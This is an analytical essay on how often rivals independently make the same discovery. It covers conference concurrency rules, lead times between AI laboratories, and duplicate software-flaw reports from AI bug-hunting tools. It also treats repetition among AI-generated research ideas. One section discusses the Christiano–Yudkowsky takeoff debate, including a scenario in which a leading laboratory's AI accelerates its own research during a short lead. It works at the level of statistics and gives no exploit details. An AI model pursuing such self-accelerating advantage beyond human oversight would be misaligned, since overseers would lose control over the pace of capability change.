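Conferences have rules for papers that appear too late for authors to take into account. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, excuses authors from discussing work that became public less than two months before the deadline. Its *Peer-review Ethics* tells reviewers to treat such work as independent, concurrent research. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology, uses three months. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* say it is unreasonable to expect a time-consuming comparison with anything more recent.

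Organisers probably have these rules because close calls happen, but the rules do not imply that a large share of papers are duplicates. If rivals finished the same work at the rate estimated for new protein structures, 0.22 per year, the chance of a rival paper in the two months before a deadline would be about 3.6%. That would produce about 360 disputes among 10,000 submissions, enough to justify a rule. The rules also cover papers that are only related, which are much more common than duplicates.

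Organisers also do not check whether the work was independent. A team could read a rival's preprint seven weeks before the deadline, take a useful idea from it and still benefit from the ICML rule. Patent interferences had a similar three-month limit, but most rivals filed while applications were still confidential. Machine learning preprints, by contrast, are public from the first day.

Such rules also change how many duplicates get published. A team that loses by a month can still submit its paper, so there should be fewer of Merton's forestalled multiples. This makes the literature a better record of near-ties than patents are, but a higher rate of visible duplicates in machine learning would not necessarily mean that more researchers are near the same idea.

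The number of submissions roughly indicates how many people are searching for new ideas. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* describes a rapid rise in submissions across machine learning conferences, especially in the past year. But much of the growth comes from papers with no author qualified to review for the conference, which made up about 20% of ICLR submissions in 2026. If inexperienced authors are less likely to solve difficult problems, the number of papers has grown faster than the number of people close to the harder ideas.

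More researchers do not necessarily mean more researchers per idea. When a field doubles in size, λ doubles if everyone works on the original problems, but stays the same if they spread over twice as many equally difficult ones. Submission totals are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires counting the teams working on particular problems, which the papers on Gumbel-softmax make partly possible.

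### Gaps between laboratories

The companies that build the most capable AI systems seldom stay ahead of each other for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a capability index. It reports that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about four months.

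A score on the index combines the effects of many ideas, as well as the amount of data and computing power, and two laboratories can reach the same score by different means. These gaps are therefore not a reliable measure of how long one laboratory takes to rediscover another's ideas. If they were, a four-month expected lead would correspond to a hazard of about 3 per year, far above the estimates for protein structures and software flaws.

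Release schedules alone could produce the frequent changes in the lead. Suppose two laboratories improve at the same steady rate and each releases a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks after the other. The lead will change every seven weeks even if they have no ideas in common. The public record also shows when a laboratory releases a model, not when it finishes one, so a laboratory that appears to be behind may already have a better model it hasn't released.

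Laboratories also catch up without rediscovering anything. They read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, who know which approaches worked and which failed. They can train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, which transfers some of its abilities without revealing how the rival produced them. Many buy the same chips, so a faster generation can raise their scores at about the same time. If open developers did nothing except copy methods four months after they appeared, they would trail by four months even though their rediscovery rate was zero.

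Secrecy causes an error in the other direction. Two companies may use the same unpublished training method without knowing that the other does, just as two groups may know of the same undisclosed software flaw. Outside observers could not count such duplicates, and the six cases above exclude them because they cover only methods that both teams published.

Asking laboratories about particular ideas would give better evidence. When one laboratory publishes a method, an independent body could ask the others, in confidence, whether they had already tried it and when. Their answers would be similar to the confidential deposits in the protein archive. The body could also count the laboratories that had tested the idea and wrongly rejected it, which is not possible from the index or the published literature.

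### From crowded search to gradual progress

The number of researchers near the same idea matters in a long-running dispute about how suddenly AI might become far more capable. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the change would probably be gradual. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly worse version is usually easier to build and almost as useful, so someone should build the worse version first. He defined a gradual change as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year. He thought nuclear weapons were probably the best historical counterexample, but that there were special physical reasons for a sudden jump in that case.

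If many researchers are near an idea, the first to find it should expect only a short lead. At a hazard of 6 per year, for example, the expected lead is two months. Christiano's conclusion fits the six cases quite well in this respect, since the second team in each case published within about two months.

But a short lead does not by itself make progress gradual. If a single idea is worth a year of ordinary progress and rivals find it two months after the first laboratory, the best system still improves by a year's worth at once. The rivals only limit how long that laboratory has the system to itself. For progress to look smooth, large advances must also come in small pieces, and Christiano's point about worse versions is meant to show that they do. If the same idea consists of 12 parts worth a month each, and different teams find them at different times, the best system improves in small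 steps.

The machine learning cases also provide some support for Ogburn's view that new inventions build on existing ones. The variational autoencoder combined a recognition model, recent methods for large datasets and decades-old mathematical identities. Gumbel-softmax changed one step of a known trick, and the sparse attention of 2025 followed about five years of related designs. However, such ideas are the most likely to be discovered simultaneously, because anyone familiar with the parts could combine them. The list of simultaneous discoveries would therefore include them even if other advances came in much larger steps.

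In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that progress could be much more abrupt. This could happen if, for example, the leading laboratory used its advance to speed up its own research. If it worked ten times as fast as before, it would make 20 months of ordinary progress during a two-month lead. Whether a lead is short enough to be safe therefore depends on what the laboratory can do with it, and the frequency of simultaneous discoveries does not measure that.

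Another reply is that nobody else may be seeking the few ideas that matter most. Suppose 95 of every 100 ideas have a hazard of 6 per year and the other five have a hazard of 0.05. The average hazard is about 5.7, which suggests an expected lead of about two months. But the expected lead for each of the five is 20 years, and there is less than a 10% chance that anyone else will find a given one within two years, so a list of multiples would almost never include them. If most of the long-run progress comes from those five, the average is badly misleading.

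Evidence from other fields somewhat weakens this reply. Problems that look important attract more people to work on them, and AI companies have strong financial reasons to look for anything that would put them ahead. But this applies only to ideas whose importance people can see beforehand, and the famous inventions Potter studied are only weak evidence about other ideas.

The history of the variational autoencoder offers some support for the reply. The essential identities had been available for decades, and researchers had applied them to a related problem by 2009. A team that worked out the whole model that year would have been about four years ahead if everyone else had kept to the actual dates. By late 2013, a team with the same idea was only weeks ahead. Many researchers can start working on an idea quite suddenly, so short gaps between papers are compatible with a much longer lead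 for someone who starts before they do.

On balance, the machine learning cases support a limited version of Christiano's argument. When many researchers recognise a problem and published tools can solve it, a laboratory should expect a rival within months. These cases give little reason to extend this to every idea. A fairer test would take the components that nearly all large language models now share, such as the transformer architecture and the Adam training method, and check whether anyone else was close to each one when it appeared. It should include components whose value became clear only later. If most of the components tested also had a rival within a year, the reply would be much weaker.

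## Duplicate finds when the searchers are AI systems

AI systems now do some of the searching, especially for flaws in software, which makes it harder to say how many searchers there are. A thousand copies of one language model all have the same training, so they may find little more than a few different searchers would.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and 1,000 searchers find an average of 2.5 each, or about 2,500 finds in total. If the searchers are people with varied knowledge, each with a 2.5% chance of finding any given flaw, then each flaw has about 25 finders and none is missed. If they are copies of one model that can recognise only five of the flaws, and each copy has a 50% chance of finding each of those five, then each of the five has about 500 finders and the other 95 have none.

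Real models are less extreme than this, because they choose their words partly at random and two copies seldom search in exactly the same way. The number of searchers to count also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to keep a flaw secret should count every copy, since any of them could find it, but a measure of how thoroughly a program has been searched should use the number of independent searchers that would cover the same ground.

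### The same flaw from different people

Maintainers of open-source software began to describe such duplicates in spring 2026. Clemens Lang wrote on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the period in which those who know of a flaw agree to keep it secret. Greg KH (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the Linux kernel's developers were seeing the same thing within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complained of "enormous duplication" in AI reports to the kernel's security list, as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *linux head says ai tools are great but theyre making the security* (2026).

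The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to report such bugs to the security team at once, often on the same day. iTnews reports in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* that a parallel find led to the early disclosure of a Linux flaw.

The maintainers do not say what share of flaws had a second finder. Even a modest share would imply a high hazard, because the periods are so short. If 10% of flaws had a second finder within a week, the hazard would be about 5.5 per year and the expected lead would be about two months. That hazard is roughly six times the one implied by Chrome's first-month rate in the 2017 study.

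The few figures that individuals have given disagree. SecurityWeek's *Will AI Kill the Bug Bounty Industry?* quotes Cassim Khouani, who earns rewards by reporting flaws to companies, as saying that he searched overnight with Anthropic's model Claude and got ten bugs, half of them duplicates. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message from ROI AI's sales address (2026), claimed little evidence of duplicates. The sender had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate.

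Both results could come from a true duplicate rate of around 20%, although the two people were searching different software. Five duplicates out of ten are compatible with a rate from about 19% to 81%, and none out of twelve with any rate up to about 22%. The word "yet" also implies that the count of zero could rise, since an overloaded project may not have checked the reports. Khouani's rate may be high partly because the programme he reported to was taking weeks to assess reports, which left more time for duplicates to arrive, as Microsoft's slow patches did.

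The duplicates most likely occur because so many people use the same tools. In *The Mythos moment, accelerating exploits, CVE Program under pressure*, YesWeHack reports from its own survey that 91% of the hunters on its bounty platform use AI tools, and quotes one who describes everyone pointing a Claude subscription at all their targets. This is an unusually strong form of common exposure. Inventors at a standards meeting receive the same documents but still have to come up with the invention themselves, whereas people who run the same model on the same code leave much of that step to the model.

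Finds may also bunch together after a new model comes out. A flaw could sit unnoticed in the code for 20 years, have five finders in the week after a release, and then, if nobody fixed it, have few more until the next one. A hazard measured in that week would greatly overstate how quickly people would find the remaining flaws.

Participants on oss-security also worried that a model might pass on what its users tell it. If someone uses a model to write a patch for a secret flaw, the text could end up in training data and help somebody else find the flaw. Greg Dahlman pointed out that embargoes last at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model. His argument is convincing for duplicates that arrive within days, and suggests that those finders are at least not getting the flaw from each other.

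### Duplicates and invalid reports

Maintainers receive many AI reports that describe no real flaw, and complaints about AI reports often don't separate these from duplicates. An invalid report is no evidence that anyone was close to a discovery. Other reports describe a real bug that is not a security problem, and according to the kernel documentation, most of the reports its security team receives are of this kind. CyberScoop reports in *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop* that the code-hosting company GitHub tightened its definition of a complete report because many people were submitting theoretical flaws without showing that they worked.

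The two problems can change independently, as they did for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to a security executive quoted by SecurityWeek, curl ended its reward programme in January 2026 because more than 95% of submissions were AI-generated junk. A few months later, curl's lead developer wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) that report quality was higher than ever and that he was spending almost all his days working through the reports.

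*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) counted invalid and duplicate reports separately. Seven models searched 12 parts of Windows and submitted 334 reports. Of these, 58 failed validation, 28 were valid but repeated something the same model had already reported, and 248 were new for that model. The two models that found the most flaws had 11 invalid reports out of 203 (5%), while the other five had 47 out of 131 (36%). But about 10% of valid reports were duplicates in both groups. Counting every report that added nothing new as a duplicate would have made the weaker models seem to repeat themselves much more, because more of their reports were invalid.

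### How much copies of one model repeat each other

Repeated runs under controlled conditions better show how many independent searchers the copies amount to. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models look for bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws, in early-2025 versions of 20 open-source projects. They compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They also ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3 five times. On average, another run of the same model repeated 57% of a run's findings for Luna and 63% for Muse Spark.

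A single Muse Spark run found 15.9% of the bugs that maintainers went on to fix, and five runs together found 26.7%. Five independent searchers, each with a 15.9% chance of finding any given bug, would have found about 58%. The five runs found only as many as about 1.8 such searchers would have.

Some of that shortfall exists because some bugs are easier to find than others. Even five people with nothing in common would find the easy bugs first and repeat each other. Paina and colleagues also gave every run the same instructions and divided the code into the same small groups of files each time. Bug hunters who write their own prompts should overlap less.

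Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 model set-ups twice each on one production codebase whose flaws were not yet public. They measured overlap as the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in either, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. If a set-up's two runs found the same number of flaws, each repeated between 52% and 91% of the other's finds. A second copy therefore adds little coverage for some set-ups, while for others almost half of its finds are new.

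Repetition also depends on the kind of find. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) scanned the same code five times with each model set-up. Of the flaws the models reported that Snyk's own scanner had also found, 85% appeared in all five runs. Only 14% of their other reports appeared in all five, and about half appeared just once. Some of those one-off reports are probably mistakes. But Paina and colleagues found the same general pattern in a study where judges confirmed most findings as real bugs. Nearly every run reported the same core of findings, and a very long tail of other findings appeared only rarely.

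Two strangers using the same model should therefore expect to find the same common ideas, but many of the rarer ideas each finds will be ones the other did not.

### When the models are different

Using models from different companies should reduce duplicate finds, but their makers train them on much of the same public text and code. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 real flaws that AI systems had previously discovered. One scan by each of the four leading models found 68 flaws in total, on average, while four scans by the best single model found 65. The gain looks tiny, but it somewhat understates the value of variety because the other three models were weaker than the best one. All 40 scans in one version of the test together found 84 flaws.

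Paina and colleagues found that different models usually miss the same bugs. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that none of nine Luna runs had found, and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine had found. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type, the chance would have been between 12% and 17% however many Luna runs had found the bug.

The comparison with human maintainers suggests that the overlap between runs is not only because some bugs are easy for anybody to find. Within the same type of bug, Luna runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Models reported more faulty calculations and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to accept. However, the maintainers' list includes only the bugs they chose to fix, often after a user complained,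 and they may have noticed many others that they left alone.

Shared habits distort any overlap-based estimate of the number of bugs. The next table applies the capture-recapture formula to PROBE's figures, using either another run of the same model or the maintainers' fixes as the second search.

| Model | Estimated pool, from another run of the same model | Estimated pool, from maintainers' fixes |
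|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,900 | 36,500 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 13,300 | 52,700 |

All four estimates are for the same 20 projects. The estimates from repeated runs are far lower because they count only the bugs a particular model tends to report, and they differ from each other because Muse Spark tends to report more. The estimates from maintainers' fixes also differ, but mostly because more of Muse Spark's findings were invalid. Without the invalid findings, both are roughly 35,000.

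Even that number, about one bug for every 33 lines of code, is probably too high. Models and maintainers seem to look for different kinds of bugs, which reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate. The true number of bugs probably lies between the figures in the two columns. Comparing two different models would not settle the question, because their shared training lowers the estimate by an unknown amount.

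Galea Curmi and Wilde's data show how far an estimate based on overlap can fall below the true number. Their best set-up, GLM-5.3, found an average of 121 security flaws per run and 160 across two runs combined, so about 82 were found in both. The formula puts the pool at no more than 179 flaws, but the 24 set-ups together found 265. Only one model found each of 38 of these. If every flaw had been equally easy to find and the models had searched independently, the expected number of flaws found by only one model would have been less than one. Some models evidently find flaws that nearly all the others miss, so adding different kinds of models widens the search, but slowly.

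### New flaws in well-searched code

While maintainers were complaining about duplicates, AI systems were also finding many flaws that people had missed for years. Firefox is a good test because security researchers have examined it for decades. According to Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, an article for the bounty company HackerOne, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned about 6,000 Firefox files in two weeks in early 2026. Anthropic filed 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed 22 as security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. In April, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws. A newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found 271 of them.

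Aggarwal and Singh explain why a steady supply of new finds points to a large pool. Suppose that two searches put in equal effort and that developers fix everything the first one finds before the second begins. If the first search finds n1 flaws and the second finds n2, the drop between them shows what fraction of the pool each search removes. This gives

pool = n1² / (n1 − n2)

If the first search finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, each removes a quarter of the flaws remaining, so there were 320 at the start. If they find 800 and 720, each removes a tenth, and there were 8,000. These numbers are invented. When the drop between searches is small, a slight change in either count can change the estimate considerably. If the second search found 740 flaws instead of 720, the estimate would rise to about 10,700.

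The formula fails on the Firefox figures, giving a negative estimate of the pool, because the later model found many more flaws than the earlier one. The searches were not equal, because Anthropic had a better model by April and may have spent more effort, and the two counts may use different standards for what qualifies. The figures do show that the February search missed most of the reachable flaws. An estimate from one generation of models covers only what that generation can find, and the next generation may show that the pool is much larger.

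For the same reason, a search that finds little is weak evidence that little remains. Mythos Preview scanned 178,000 lines of curl and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's developers judged only one of them, a minor flaw, to be real. CyberScoop reports that Stenberg took this as a sign that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Yet Stenberg writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the curl release planned for 14 October 2026 fixes 22 vulnerabilities. Some of them may be in code written since the scan, but a program with few vulnerabilities left probably wouldn't yield so many at once.

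Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, but this restriction achieves little if cheap public models can find the same flaws. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller models. However, Aisle gave the models the relevant piece of code and hints about what to look for. With this help, all eight models it tested recognised a fairly simple flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully identified a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

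A model that always recognises a flaw when shown the right 50 lines of code may still have a tiny chance of finding it in a million. Herbert Simon gave his colleagues similar help at lunch when he reduced Planck's problem to a puzzle about curves, which they then solved. When the security firm Semgrep gave several models only the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities, none found either. HoF-Bench is better evidence that cheap models can find flaws, since the best of them found 65 of 95 in four scans. But AI systems had already found all 95, so these flaws are likely to be easier for AI to find than the average undiscovered flaw.

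### Research ideas

Two searchers may find the same software flaw because it exists in the code. Open-ended questions have no fixed set of answers, so repetition is better evidence about the model itself. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model write 4,000 short research ideas on a topic, and about 200 (5%) remained after they used a similarity score to remove near-duplicates.

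A reader who mistook the 4,000 ideas for the work of 4,000 researchers would have concluded that about 20 people were near each idea, but one model generated them all. The 5% figure depends on the similarity threshold, as do Bikard's counts of twin papers, and the models of 2024 are long out of date. But better models would not by themselves remove the problem, because each could still repeat the ideas it tends to generate.

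*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues (2025), found that different models repeat each other as well. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. People also compare time to a river, so the example doesn't show that the models are less varied than 1,250 people would be. Showing that would require people's answers to the same question, much as PROBE needed the maintainers' fixes.

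Because of this repetition, a laboratory that uses AI systems to propose experiments gets diminishing returns from running more copies, and a rival with a similar model is likely to get the same proposals. If so, the laboratory's lead on an idea that models readily suggest would be short, while an idea they rarely suggest could go unnoticed for a long time, even with millions of copies running.

### Open problems in mathematics

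We can learn very little about overlap between AI systems from a handful of solutions, even in mathematics, where a problem is either solved or not. Suppose four models each try the same 68 open problems, and one solves two while the other three solve none.

No problem then has two solvers, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how often the models would solve the same problems. The other three models have six chances between them to match the two solutions. If each has a 20% probability of succeeding, independent of the others, all six will fail 26% of the time. Even at 39%, all six would fail about one time in 20.

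It would also be weak evidence that the successful model was the best. If all four models were equally able and chance determined which one found each of the two solutions, the same model would find both a quarter of the time.

Running more attempts at each problem would help more than adding problems. If each model tried the two solved problems 50 times, researchers could estimate its chance of solving each one and see whether the problem it solves more often is also easier for the other models. If two systems separately solved the same problem, researchers would still need to check for a common source, such as a recent paper that contained the decisive step.
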